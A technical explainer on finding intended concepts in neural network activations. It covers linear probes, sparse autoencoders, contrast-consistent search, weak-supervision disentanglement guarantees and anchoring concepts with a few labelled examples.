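# Using weak supervision and targeted training to find intended concepts in neural networks

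## What concept discovery is and why it can settle on the wrong concept

Concept discovery is the search for how a trained neural network represents properties of its inputs. For each input, every layer of the network computes a vector of numbers, called its activation, and passes it to the next layer. A concept is any property of inputs that the network may represent in its activations, such as a colour, a profession or the truth of a sentence. Researchers look for concepts to monitor a network, explain its outputs or change them. They often start with a particular concept in mind, called the target concept.

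Concepts are hard to find in single entries of the vector, called neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) start from the hypothesis that this is due to superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than a layer has entries by giving each concept a direction in activation space instead of its own entry. The layers they studied in Pythia-70M, a small language model, have 512 entries, so their activation space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions. Any further directions overlap with these, so the presence of one concept affects the readings for others. This interference stays tolerable as long as only a few concepts are present in any one input.

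### Probes and dictionaries

If concepts are directions, a researcher with labels can look for a concept's direction by training a linear probe, which is a linear classifier on activations. The probe computes $p = \sigma(\theta^\top \phi(x) + b)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the activation for input $x$, $\theta$ is the direction to learn, $b$ is an offset and $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts $\theta$ and $b$ to bring $p$ close to 1 for inputs labeled "yes" and close to 0 for the rest.

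A probe is trained to find the target concept, but it needs a label for every training example, and training can settle on any direction that separates the two classes. If every true sentence in the training set is short and every false one is long, a probe for sentence length scores as well as a probe for truth. Length is then a proxy, a different concept that agrees with the target on the available data and is found instead.

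Unsupervised methods do without labels and look for structure in the activations themselves. The sparse autoencoder is the one that matters most below. It is a small network that rebuilds activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues it turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ into a list of coefficients $\mathbf{c}$, and the coefficients back into an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$:

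$$\mathbf{c}=\mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{b}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}=M^{\top}\mathbf{c}=\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row $\mathbf{f}_i$ of the matrix $M$ is a direction of length 1, and that direction together with its strength $c_i$ is a feature. There are more rows than the activation has entries, twice as many in some of their dictionaries. Training minimises

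$$\mathcal{L}=\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2+\alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1 ,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the coefficients times a constant $\alpha$. The penalty makes it expensive to use many features at once. A common later variant, TopK, drops the penalty, keeps the $k$ largest coefficients and sets the others to zero.

Nothing in this loss refers to a concept, so the researcher has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model read passages on which a feature was active, write a description, and use the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. They scored each feature by the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features of one dictionary, a feature for the letter "w" and words beginning with it scored 0.55, a feature for legal terms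 0.19, and a feature for "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11. On average, the dictionary's features scored higher than neurons, random directions and principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), although their advantage was very small in the last layer. A researcher who wants one particular concept has to search through a list of such features, which may not include it.

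### Which concepts a dictionary learns first

A dictionary has a limited number of entries, and training uses them where they lower the loss most, so the intended concept may not get one. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows which concepts get entries in an idealised case. Suppose concept $i$ is present in a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, always at size 1, and all concepts point in perpendicular directions. Without an entry, the concept adds a squared error of 1 to the loss whenever it is present. With an entry, the error disappears and only a sparsity penalty $\lambda$ remains. The entry therefore lowers the loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$ on average, and the loss is lowest when the $N$ available entries cover the $N$ most frequent concepts.

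The same calculation applies to concepts of unequal size. Leaving out a concept of size $a_i$ adds $a_i^2$ to the loss each time the concept occurs, so if the penalty counts active entries, giving the concept an entry lowers the expected loss by $p_i(a_i^2-\lambda)$. Making a concept ten times larger therefore has roughly the same effect as making it a hundred times more frequent. Frequent concepts and concepts with large variance come first, and a concept that is both rare and faint comes last, even if it is the one the researcher wants.

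Some concepts may need more than one dimension. A compass bearing, for example, would lie on a circle. A dictionary can keep lowering its loss on such a concept by covering the circle with ever narrower entries. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues that included a single very frequent concept of this kind, a dictionary of 100 million entries discovered only 3 million concepts. When they also let the points vary in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early and the dictionary did not cover the shape in this way. They leave open whether real networks behave like the first simulation.

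The sparsity penalty also favours combining concepts. If two perpendicular concepts always occur together, each at size 1, two separate entries need coefficients that add up to 2. A single entry pointing midway between them reconstructs the activation just as well with a coefficient of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists such composite features among the limitations of sparse autoencoders, along with absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for musicians might stay inactive on drummers because drummers have their own entry.

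Language models contain massive activations, which are huge values in a few entries at a few positions in the text. These values hardly depend on what the text is about. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied ten language models and found that in the middle layers these values put between 70 and 99.9 per cent of all variance along a single direction. Squared error weights each direction by its variance, so a dictionary can score very well by getting that one direction right. The paper's dictionaries for the model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance in all other directions unexplained.

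The same direction distorts the choice of features to study. A common way to rank features is to delete each one and measure how much the model's predictions worsen. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 features that Delisle and Tan ranked highest by this method had no counterpart in a dictionary trained from a different random start. Removing the dominant direction before training raised the share of the top 50 that recurred to between 73 and 99.5 per cent, but across whole dictionaries only 44 to 68 per cent of features recurred. These figures depend on the measure and the training. *Position* (2025), which argues that the field should prioritise consistent features, uses a different score and reports a consistency of about 0.80 for TopK dictionaries on language-model activations. Even a feature that recurs in every run can still represent something other than the target concept.

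### Why unlabelled data cannot fix the axes

A bigger dictionary or more text may bring in rarer concepts, but work on disentangled representations revealed an obstacle that unlimited data would not remove. In a disentangled representation, each coordinate encodes only one underlying factor of the data, such as the size or brightness of a simple object in a picture. The coordinate for a factor stays the same when other factors change (consistency), and changing the factor changes only that coordinate (restrictiveness).

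Let size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ be independent, and let each follow the standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is $\frac{1}{2\pi}e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$. It depends only on the distance from the origin, so a scatter plot of many pictures is a round cloud. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

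Each new variable has mean 0 and variance $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of $z_2$ and $z_1$, which is zero. Since the new variables are jointly Gaussian, zero covariance means they are independent, so they have the same joint distribution as $z_1$ and $z_2$.

Suppose a program draws pictures from two independent factors, size and brightness. A second program starts from $u_1$ ("large and bright") and $u_2$ ("small and bright") as its independent factors, rotates them back to size and brightness, and then draws in the same way. Both programs produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so the pictures give no evidence about which pair of factors generated them. If a method happens to return size and brightness, each of its coordinates is a mixture of the second program's two factors.

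Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem is not limited to Gaussians, but arises for any two or more independent factors whose distribution has a density. The proof reduces the general case to the Gaussian one. It replaces each factor with its cumulative probability, which is uniform between 0 and 1, and transforms each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian. It then applies an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) with no zero entries and reverses the first two steps. The result has the same distribution as the original factors, but each of its coordinates depends on all of them. Infinitely many matrices work, so there are infinitely many rival sets of factors. More samples do not help, because the argument is about the distribution itself.

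The theorem applies to arbitrary data and to methods that assume nothing about the data. Locatello and colleagues note that real data may have structure which a suitable method can exploit. A sparse autoencoder assumes that each activation is a sum of a few directions. If size and brightness were sparse, each of them zero in most pictures, the scatter plot would look like a cross, and rotating it by 45 degrees would give a visibly different plot. Cunningham and colleagues cite both experiments and theory in which an $\ell_1$ penalty recovers the directions that generated the data. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out dictionaries, but their success depends on an assumption that nobody can verify from the activations alone. Even where the assumption holds, the researcher gets a list of directions without labels for the concepts they represent.

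The assumptions built into the methods of the time were not enough. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew. The choice of method explained 37 per cent of the variance in how well the models separated the factors. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59 per cent, and the random seed accounted for the rest. No score computed without labels reliably picked out the good runs. Settings that had worked best on one data set matched or beat randomly chosen settings on another in 59.3 per cent of trials, on the same measure of disentanglement. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) therefore advised researchers to use a few labels or weak supervision.

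### A search for truth that found other things

Language models seemed to offer a better case, because truth has a logical structure that size and brightness lack. A statement and its negation cannot both be true. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues published in 2023, uses this constraint as a training signal, so it needs no labels. Labels are a problem when the target is what a model knows, because people can only label statements using their own knowledge.

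The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both, and the researcher records the activation of one layer for each. Rescaling the "yes" activations and the "no" activations separately, so that both groups have the same mean and spread, takes out most of the trivial difference between the two endings. A linear probe $p$ then minimises, summed over all pairs,

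$$\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2 ,$$

where $x^+$ is the "yes" text and $x^-$ the "no" text. The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would also achieve that, and the minimum is there to penalise it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features satisfy this condition as well as knowledge does. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as having an even number of letters, a probe can output $h$ for the "yes" text and $1-h$ for the "no" text, where $h$ is 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The outputs add up to 1 and the smaller of them is 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value. They also proved that, for a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe can be converted into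 one that has the same loss and classifies by any other property.

The theorems prove that such probes exist, though most of them may not be expressible as linear probes. The theorems do not predict which one training will reach. That depends on the model, the prompt and the optimiser, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments.

In the starkest of these experiments, they added a meaningless feature to film reviews from IMDb. The target was whether a review is positive or negative. They built each pair by ending the prompt with "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. They then added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews, and "Shed" for the other half. They took activations from layer 30 of the 80 layers in Chinchilla-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They ran contrast-consistent search from 50 random starts and compared it with two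 standard unsupervised methods, principal component analysis and k-means clustering.

All three methods classified the reviews with high accuracy without the planted words, but their accuracy fell to chance, 50 per cent, when the words were added. Principal component analysis and k-means sorted the texts by "Banana" and "Shed" instead. Contrast-consistent search did the same in many of its runs, with 100 per cent accuracy. A probe trained with labels still classified the reviews well, so the information about them was present.

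Farquhar and colleagues also tested distractions more likely to occur in real data than a text ending in "Banana". They inserted a sentence in which a character called Alice gives a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion of the review, and the methods tracked Alice's opinion and ignored the review. In a further test, the prompt only showed that Alice avoids the right answer when a text is about a company. Almost half of the runs of contrast-consistent search then followed Alice's answers on company texts, while the other two methods mostly kept to the correct topic. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model tuned to follow instructions, was less affected by the planted words, and the methods tracked Alice's opinion in this model only after she repeated it several times. On a topic-classification data set, the correct answer was the most prominent direction in Chinchilla's activations, and principal component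 analysis and k-means did well despite the planted words. This is consistent with the methods finding the most prominent feature, which is sometimes the target. On the same data, contrast-consistent search found the correct answer in some runs and the planted words in others. The consistency condition seems to contribute little, because contrast-consistent search agreed with principal component analysis, which does not use the condition, more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would.

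The experiments used models that are long out of date, but the proofs do not depend on the model. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats recovering a specified structure as separate from the reconstruction and sparsity that the loss rewards. Recovery can depend heavily on choices that a researcher cannot check in a real network. In a synthetic test cited in the survey, with 128 known features, a TopK dictionary recovered 98.4 per cent of them with 20 coefficients active and 23.4 per cent with 50.

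When the target is known in advance, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparing dictionary features with a supervised probe that is trained on the original activations and has access to the same information. In one such comparison, stronger baselines on the original activations reduced the dictionary's apparent advantage. In a test of steering a model towards a chosen output language, directions computed from labelled activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for dictionary features, but the two methods used different layers, which makes the comparison less clear. Lamsiyah and colleagues still consider dictionaries useful for exploration, when no target has been chosen in advance.

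### Signals that aim the search

A researcher looking for a particular concept needs to put information about it into the training. Weak supervision is information about the concept that doesn't include a correct label for every example. It can come from labels on a few examples, pairs of examples, the model's own output, or text from a chosen domain.

Training can use a few labelled examples, called anchor examples, to move a concept to a place in the representation that the researcher chose in advance.

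Pairs don't require a record of the target's value. In a share pair, the target is the only factor that stays the same, and in a change pair, it is the only factor that differs. In the round cloud of sizes and brightnesses, two pictures that differ only in brightness lie along the brightness axis, but both of their coordinates differ in the twin's system. A collection of such pairs therefore distinguishes the size and brightness axes from the twin's, which no number of single pictures could do.

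Using the model's own output helps with the problem of large but inconsequential variance. An end-to-end dictionary is a sparse autoencoder trained to preserve the model's output rather than its activations, so a direction has to affect the predictions to get dictionary entries. Training on text from a chosen domain helps with rare concepts. For example, drug interactions are rare in general web text but common in medical text, so using medical text raises their $p_i$ in Michaud and colleagues' sum. A sparse autoencoder fine-tuned on text from a chosen domain is called a specialised sparse autoencoder.

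Any of these signals can introduce its own proxy for the intended concept. If all the anchor examples for "surgeon" describe men, they indicate gender as much as profession. An edit meant to change only a sentence's politeness may also lengthen it. Domain text makes the domain's whole vocabulary and style more frequent along with the target concept. A direction can affect the model's output for reasons unrelated to the concept the researcher wants.

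## What each kind of supervision can and cannot pin down

Before collecting labels or pairs, a researcher has to state the target concept and how the result will be used. Suppose the target is a person's profession, in texts that also vary in length and in the person's gender. A monitor that reads profession from the activations needs a coordinate that varies with profession but not with length or gender. Deleting profession from the activations requires that no other coordinate carry information about it. A supervision signal that ensures one of these properties may not help with the other.

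In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out which kind of supervision guarantees which property. They assumed that a fixed function $g^*$ turns a list of factors $s$ into an image $x$. An encoder $e$ turns $x$ into a list of coordinates, or codes, one for each factor. We write $s_I$ for the target and $s_{\setminus I}$ for all other factors, and $e_I$ and $e_{\setminus I}$ for the corresponding codes.

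### Consistency and restrictiveness

The target's code is consistent if

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|e_I(g^*(s_I,s_{\setminus I}))-e_I(g^*(s_I,s'_{\setminus I}))\big\|^2=0 .$$

To compute this average, draw a target value once, then draw the other factors twice from the values that occur with it. For restrictiveness, draw the other factors once and the target twice, and compare the other codes:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|e_{\setminus I}(g^*(s_I,s_{\setminus I}))-e_{\setminus I}(g^*(s'_I,s_{\setminus I}))\big\|^2=0 .$$

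The target is disentangled if both equations hold.

These formulas describe reading a concept. Shu and colleagues also define versions for editing one, in which one changes a code, decodes it into an input, and has a perfect observer measure which factors changed. Their guarantees hold for both reading and editing. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) later adopted the definitions for generating counterfactuals.

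In practice the averages are never exactly zero, and their size depends on the scale of the codes. Shu and colleagues therefore divide by the average for two unrelated inputs $s$ and $s'$:

$$\tilde c = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|e_I(g^*(s_I,s_{\setminus I}))-e_I(g^*(s_I,s'_{\setminus I}))\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|e_I(g^*(s))-e_I(g^*(s'))\|^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and a score of 0 means the code changes as much between two inputs with the same target value as between any two inputs. The restrictiveness score $\tilde r$ has the same form but uses the other codes instead of the target's.

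An example with two factors shows how far the scores can come apart. Let the target $s_1$ and the other factor $s_2$ be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the encoder compute

$$z_1=s_1,\qquad z_2=0.8\,s_1+0.6\,s_2 .$$

Redrawing $s_2$ does not affect $z_1$, so the consistency of code 1 is 1.00. To measure restrictiveness, we hold $s_2$ fixed and draw $s_1$ twice. The two values of $z_2$ then differ by $0.8(s_1-s_1')$, which has a mean square of $0.64\times 2=1.28$. For two unrelated inputs, the mean squared difference is 2, because $z_2$ has variance 1. The restrictiveness is therefore $1-1.28/2=0.36$.

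Code 1 reads the target perfectly, so a test of its accuracy would show no error. But deleting code 1 does not fully remove the target, because $z_2$ has a correlation of 0.8 with $s_1$, and a linear prediction from code 2 alone still recovers 64 per cent of the target's variance. Editing also fails, because raising $z_1$ by 1 while holding $z_2$ fixed forces $0.6\,s_2$ down by 0.8. This lowers $s_2$ by 1.33, which is more than the intended change in the target.

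The opposite failure occurs when the codes are $z_1=0.6\,s_1+0.8\,s_2$ and $z_2=s_2$. Restrictiveness is then 1.00 and consistency is 0.36. Deleting code 1 removes all information about the target, but code 1 is a poor monitor of the target because 64 per cent of its variance comes from the other factor.

### Rules for combining guarantees

Write $C(I)$ for "the codes in $I$ are consistent" and $R(I)$ for "they are restrictive". Neither implies the other for the same set, but Shu and colleagues proved several rules that connect different sets:

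$$\begin{aligned}
C(I)&\iff R(\setminus I)\\
C(I)\wedge C(J)&\implies C(I\cup J)\ \text{ and }\ C(I\cap J)\\
R(I)\wedge R(J)&\implies R(I\cup J)\ \text{ and }\ R(I\cap J)
\end{aligned}$$

The complement rule in the first line follows from the definitions. If redrawing every factor except profession leaves the profession code unchanged, then changing those factors affects only the other codes.

The intersection rules help when a researcher cannot vary the target alone. Suppose the pairs in one set differ only in profession and name, and the pairs in another differ only in profession and city. Each set gives restrictiveness for its two factors together, and the intersection gives it for profession alone.

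Consistency on every factor is enough for full disentanglement. For any factor $i$, consistency on each of the other factors gives consistency on them as a group by the union rule, and this is restrictiveness on $i$ by the complement rule. Restrictiveness on every factor is also enough, but the proof requires a path between any two combinations of factors that stays within the combinations in the data and changes only one of the two groups of factors at each step. If every surgeon in the data is a man and every nurse a woman, no such path connects male surgeons to female nurses.

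### What labels, pairs and rankings guarantee

To use a supervision signal, Shu and colleagues train a generator that produces inputs from codes, and require its output to have the same distribution as the supervised data. With labels on the target, the generator has to match the joint distribution of inputs and labels, using the target's code as the label. With share pairs, it produces pairs of inputs that have the same target code but different other codes, and these have to match the distribution of the real pairs. With rank pairs, the researcher draws two examples independently and records which has more of the target. This is often easier than measuring the target, as when judging which of two objects is bigger, but it works only when the target is a single factor whose values can be ordered.

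Labels, share pairs and rank pairs all guarantee consistency. For share pairs, a perfect observer finds no difference in the target within any real pair. If the generated pairs have the same distribution, the observer finds none within those either. Since the generated pairs share only the target's code, the other codes cannot affect the target.

None of these signals guarantees restrictiveness, because none of them constrains what the remaining codes may contain. Requiring code 1 to be independent of the rest doesn't rule out the bad codes in the two-factor example, as a counterexample from Shu and colleagues shows. The target $s_1$ is an angle, uniform between 0 and $2\pi$, and $(s_2,s_3)$ is a point drawn uniformly from a disc. The input is the three numbers. A second generator draws an angle $z_1$ and a point $(z_2,z_3)$ from the same distributions, but rotates the point by $z_1$ before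 output. Rotation leaves the distribution of points on the disc unchanged, so this generator produces the same data with the same labels, pairs and rankings. Its angle code is perfectly consistent, but changing that code alone also moves the point.

The restrictiveness score here is 0. If we hold the true point fixed and draw the angle twice, $(z_2,z_3)$ lands at two random places on a circle, and the average squared distance between them is the same as for unrelated inputs. But a probe for the angle on $(z_2,z_3)$ would do no better than chance, because the distribution of those codes is the same for every angle. The probe could recover the angle only if it were also given the true point. *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition* warns that common measures, which compare single variables with single factors, may miss rotations of this kind.

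Shao, Stelzner and Kersting (2022), in *Right for the Right Latent Factors*, tried to close the gap with labels. They trained a classifier to predict the target from the remaining codes, and penalised the encoder when the classifier succeeded. They claim that this guarantees restrictiveness, but they prove only that the remaining codes are statistically independent of the target. The rotated codes meet that condition and still have a restrictiveness of 0. The penalty is still useful, because it would remove the leak in the two-factor example, where code 2 correlates with the target. Their experiments also used examples that differ only in the target.

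The theory requires change pairs like these, which differ only in the target. Each is also a share pair for all the other factors, so change pairs guarantee that the other codes are consistent and, by the complement rule, that the target code is restrictive. They do not guarantee that the target code is consistent, as the second pair of codes above shows. To get both properties for one target, a researcher needs either both share pairs and change pairs, or labels on the target together with labels or share pairs for the remaining factors as a group.

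### The experiments on Shapes3D

Shu and colleagues tested these predictions on five image data sets, most thoroughly on Shapes3D. Its images of a simple object in a room vary in six factors: the colours of the floor, the wall and the object, the object's size and type, and the viewing angle. The models were generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. For share and change pairs, the discriminator saw two images at a time, so the generator also had to reproduce the relation between them. After training, Shu and colleagues fitted an encoder to recover the codes from generated images, and measured its consistency and restrictiveness.

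Each model received supervision on only one factor or, in the intersection test, on two overlapping groups of factors. The conference version of *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (2020) gives a score for every combination of supervised and measured factors.

| Supervision on one factor | Property measured | Score on the supervised factor | Scores on factors without supervision |
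|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | consistency | 0.99–1.00 | about 0 to 0.37 |
| Share pairs | consistency | 0.99–1.00 | about 0 to 0.30 |
| Rank pairs | consistency | 0.96–0.99 | about 0 to 0.48 |
| Change pairs | restrictiveness | 1.00 | 0.61–0.95 |
| Two overlapping kinds of change pair | restrictiveness | 0.95–1.00 | 0.77–0.97 |

In every case but one, a factor scored higher under supervision aimed at it than under supervision aimed at other factors. The exception was a factor in the intersection test, which scored 0.95 under its own supervision and no better than under the others. Shu and colleagues traced this to one discriminator setting under which training failed to match the distribution. Without that setting, the score rose to 1.00.

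Factors without supervision score high on restrictiveness largely because of how the score is calculated. Suppose a useless encoder mixes six independent factors evenly into every code. Redrawing one factor changes a sixth of each code's variance, so restrictiveness is $1-\tfrac16=0.83$. Holding one factor fixed and redrawing the other five changes five sixths, so consistency is only 0.17. With a thousand evenly mixed factors, restrictiveness would be 0.999. Researchers who report a restrictiveness of 0.9 therefore need to compare it with the score of a model trained without the supervision signal.

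Across all 864 models from these tests, correlations between consistency and restrictiveness for the same factor ranged from 0.56 to 0.85, while correlations between different factors ranged from −0.27 to 0.19. Models trained with a signal for only one of the two properties therefore tended to have the other as well, although the signal did not guarantee it.

Shu and colleagues credit this to inductive bias, meaning the preferences that a network's architecture and training bring to the data. They call a signal sufficient for a property only if a single training algorithm obtains that property for every data-generating process they allow. An algorithm that prefers unrotated codes would do well on ordinary pictures, but it would fail if the rotated generator were the true one. Labels, share pairs and rank pairs fail this standard for restrictiveness, so any restrictiveness that appeared with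 them must have come from the networks. Why the bias is so strong on the data sets they tried is unknown. It is also not universal. Among the unsupervised models from the large study of disentanglement methods described earlier, Shu and colleagues found one whose code for object colour was consistent but also changed the object's type. In another, the code changed only colour, but the colour it produced depended on the other factors.

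According to Shu and colleagues, this correlation led many earlier researchers to believe that labels or share pairs on a factor are enough to disentangle it. Those researchers saw well-separated codes and credited the supervision for separation that the network had contributed. One example Shu and colleagues name is *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities* (Chen and Batmanghelich, 2020), which was motivated by lung disease. Because severity is hard to express as one number, Chen and Batmanghelich used breathing tests to compute how similar two patients were, and trained a model of lung scans in which the similarity depended on only some of the codes. They also limited how much information those codes could hold, which pushes irrelevant factors out, but no term in their objective keeps information about the target out of the remaining codes.

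Their method still beat its nearest rival by more than 40 per cent on each of five benchmark data sets. Each method's score was the information that the target's codes carry about the true factor, minus the information in the most informative of the other codes. This score would fall if another code repeated the target, but it could miss a target that is spread thinly over many other codes or readable only from a combination of them. The results show that the method worked on those data sets, but not that it would work for a network with different biases.

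When Shu and colleagues supplied pairs or rankings for every factor, so that the rules predict full disentanglement, scores were consistently high on all five data sets. Some training settings again failed to match the distribution. A researcher can pick the better settings without any labels, because consistency can be estimated from share pairs and restrictiveness from change pairs. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) found that measures computed from such weak supervision may overrate imperfect representations but still rank them correctly. These measures are therefore safer for choosing between models than for certifying that a model is disentangled.

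### Where the guarantees stop

Consistency is a weak safeguard when the target and a proxy are correlated in the data, because the other factors are redrawn only from values that occur with the given target value. Suppose the target and the proxy are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, and have correlation $\rho$. A code that tracks only the proxy then has a consistency score of $\rho^2$ for the target, which is 0.81 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.98 at 0.99. If the two always coincide, the code gets a perfect score of 1.

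Shao and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits in which each digit always had the same colour. No amount of such data can separate shape from colour. They added examples with new combinations of digit and colour, built from 600 of the 60,000 training images, and the model learned to generate combinations it had never seen. The equivalent in text is to include both women and men in the share pairs for "surgeon".

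Unlisted factors are a harder problem. *Controllable Gradient Item Retrieval* (2021), which describes a method for retrieving items by their attributes, trains on comparisons for every attribute in its list and concludes from the rules that its representation is disentangled. That conclusion covers only the listed attributes. Shu and colleagues group everything a researcher can neither label nor hold constant into one leftover variable, and relax restrictiveness so that a change in the target may also change the leftover code. If $s_2$ in the two-factor example is such a leftover, the codes $z_1=s_1$ and $z_2=0.8\,s_1+0.6\,s_2$ pass the relaxed test, even though code 2 still reveals most of the target. Most of what varies in ordinary text would be leftover in this sense, so even supervising every concept on a list does not guarantee that deleting one concept's code removes that concept from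 the activations.

The guarantees also depend on the training objective. In this theory, the generator has to reproduce the data from the codes, which prevents a code from carrying no information. A simpler objective that only pulls together the target codes of each share pair can be minimized by giving every input the same target code. Chen and Batmanghelich suspect that this happened to a rival method in their comparison, and they avoided it by also using pairs labelled as dissimilar.

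Finally, the theorems assume unlimited data and factors that the input determines exactly. In practice, a few anchor examples fix the code only on those examples, and the rest depends on how the network generalises. The second assumption may also fail, because an activation may not contain every factor of the text that produced it. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) allows for a noisy relation between concepts and activations, but its framework is for extraction without supervision. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2026) replaces supervision with assumptions about how each factor acts on the observed data, and describes the identifiability of disentangled representations as not yet fully understood.

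The table below lists what each signal guarantees under the theory's assumptions. It includes pairs with no record of which factors changed, because *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proved that knowing how many changed can be enough. The theory of Shu and colleagues gives no guarantee for the model's output or for domain text, because neither contains information about whether two inputs agree on the target.

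| Signal | What the researcher supplies | Guarantee | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on the target | the target's value for each example | consistency | whether other codes also carry the target |
| Share pairs | pairs that agree only on the target | consistency | whether other codes also carry the target; the scale of the target's code |
| Rank pairs | which of two examples has more of the target | consistency, for a single ordered factor | whether other codes also carry the target; the scale of the target's code |
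| Change pairs | pairs that differ only in the target | restrictiveness | whether the target's code also carries other factors |
| Share pairs and change pairs | both kinds of pair for the same target | consistency and restrictiveness | the scale of the target's code |
| Labels, share pairs or rank pairs for every listed factor | one of these signals for each factor | consistency and restrictiveness among the listed factors | whether the leftover code carries the target |
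| Pairs with unrecorded changes | the number of factors that changed | disentanglement, under that paper's own assumptions | which code belongs to the target |
| The model's output | the model's predictions on ordinary text | none from this theory | whether a direction that affects the output is the target |
| Text from a chosen domain | a collection in which the target is more frequent | none from this theory | whether a new feature is the target or another trait of the domain |

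## Anchoring a concept with a few labelled examples

Anchor examples let a researcher decide before training which direction will represent the target concept. In 2017, Ryan Gallagher and colleagues introduced a comparable method, anchored correlation explanation, for topic models, which sort the words of a document collection into themes. The user ties a few words to a topic, and the model builds the rest of the topic around them. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) similarly reserve a direction in a neural network's activation space for a concept and pull labelled examples towards it during training.

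Researchers often study language models that are already fully trained. They can still use labels to tie concepts to chosen entries of a dictionary. The labels shape the dictionary but don't change the model's own activations.

### Loss terms that place a concept

Fraser and Wielopolski trained autoencoders, in which an encoder turns an input $x$ into a short activation $z$ and a decoder rebuilds the input from it. Before passing $z$ to the decoder, the network divides it by its own length:

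$$\hat z=\frac{z}{\|z\|_2}$$

All activations then lie on a sphere of radius 1 and can differ only in direction. For an activation $\hat z$ and any vector $\hat v$ of length 1, the dot product $\hat z\cdot\hat v$ is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat y\|_2^2+\lambda_{\text{sep}}\,\Omega_{\text{sep}}+\sum_k \ell_k\lambda_k\Omega_k ,$$

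where $\hat y$ is the rebuilt input. The factor $\ell_k$ is 1 if concept term $\Omega_k$ applies to the example and 0 if it does not, and the $\lambda$s are weights. The separation term $\Omega_{\text{sep}}$ compares all pairs of activations in a batch of $B=64$ examples:

$$\Omega_{\text{sep}}=\frac{1}{B(B-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(\hat z^{(i)}\cdot\hat z^{(j)}\big)^{100}$$

Without this penalty, activations crowd into small regions of the sphere, where an intervention on one concept would also affect its neighbours. The large exponent restricts the penalty to near-duplicates. A pair with a cosine of 0.99 contributes 0.37 to the sum, compared with 0.00003 for a pair with a cosine of 0.9. Since the exponent is even, the term also penalises pairs pointing in almost exactly opposite directions.

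There are four concept terms. In the formulas below, $\hat v$ is a direction and $D$ is a set of axes. The researcher chooses both in advance.

| Term | Formula | Examples it applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | $1-\hat z\cdot\hat v$ | labelled examples of the concept | pulls them towards $\hat v$ |
| Subspace | $\sum_{i\notin D}\hat z_i^2$ | labelled examples of the concept | pulls them onto the axes in $D$ |
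| Repulsion from a direction | $\max(0,\hat z\cdot\hat v)$ | all examples | pushes them more than 90 degrees away from $\hat v$ |
| Repulsion from a subspace | $\sum_{i\in D}\hat z_i^2$ | all examples | pushes them off the axes in $D$ |

The subspace term is for concepts such as hue that need more than one direction. It keeps the concept on the chosen axes but lets the network arrange it freely within them. The repulsion terms need no labels because they apply to every example.

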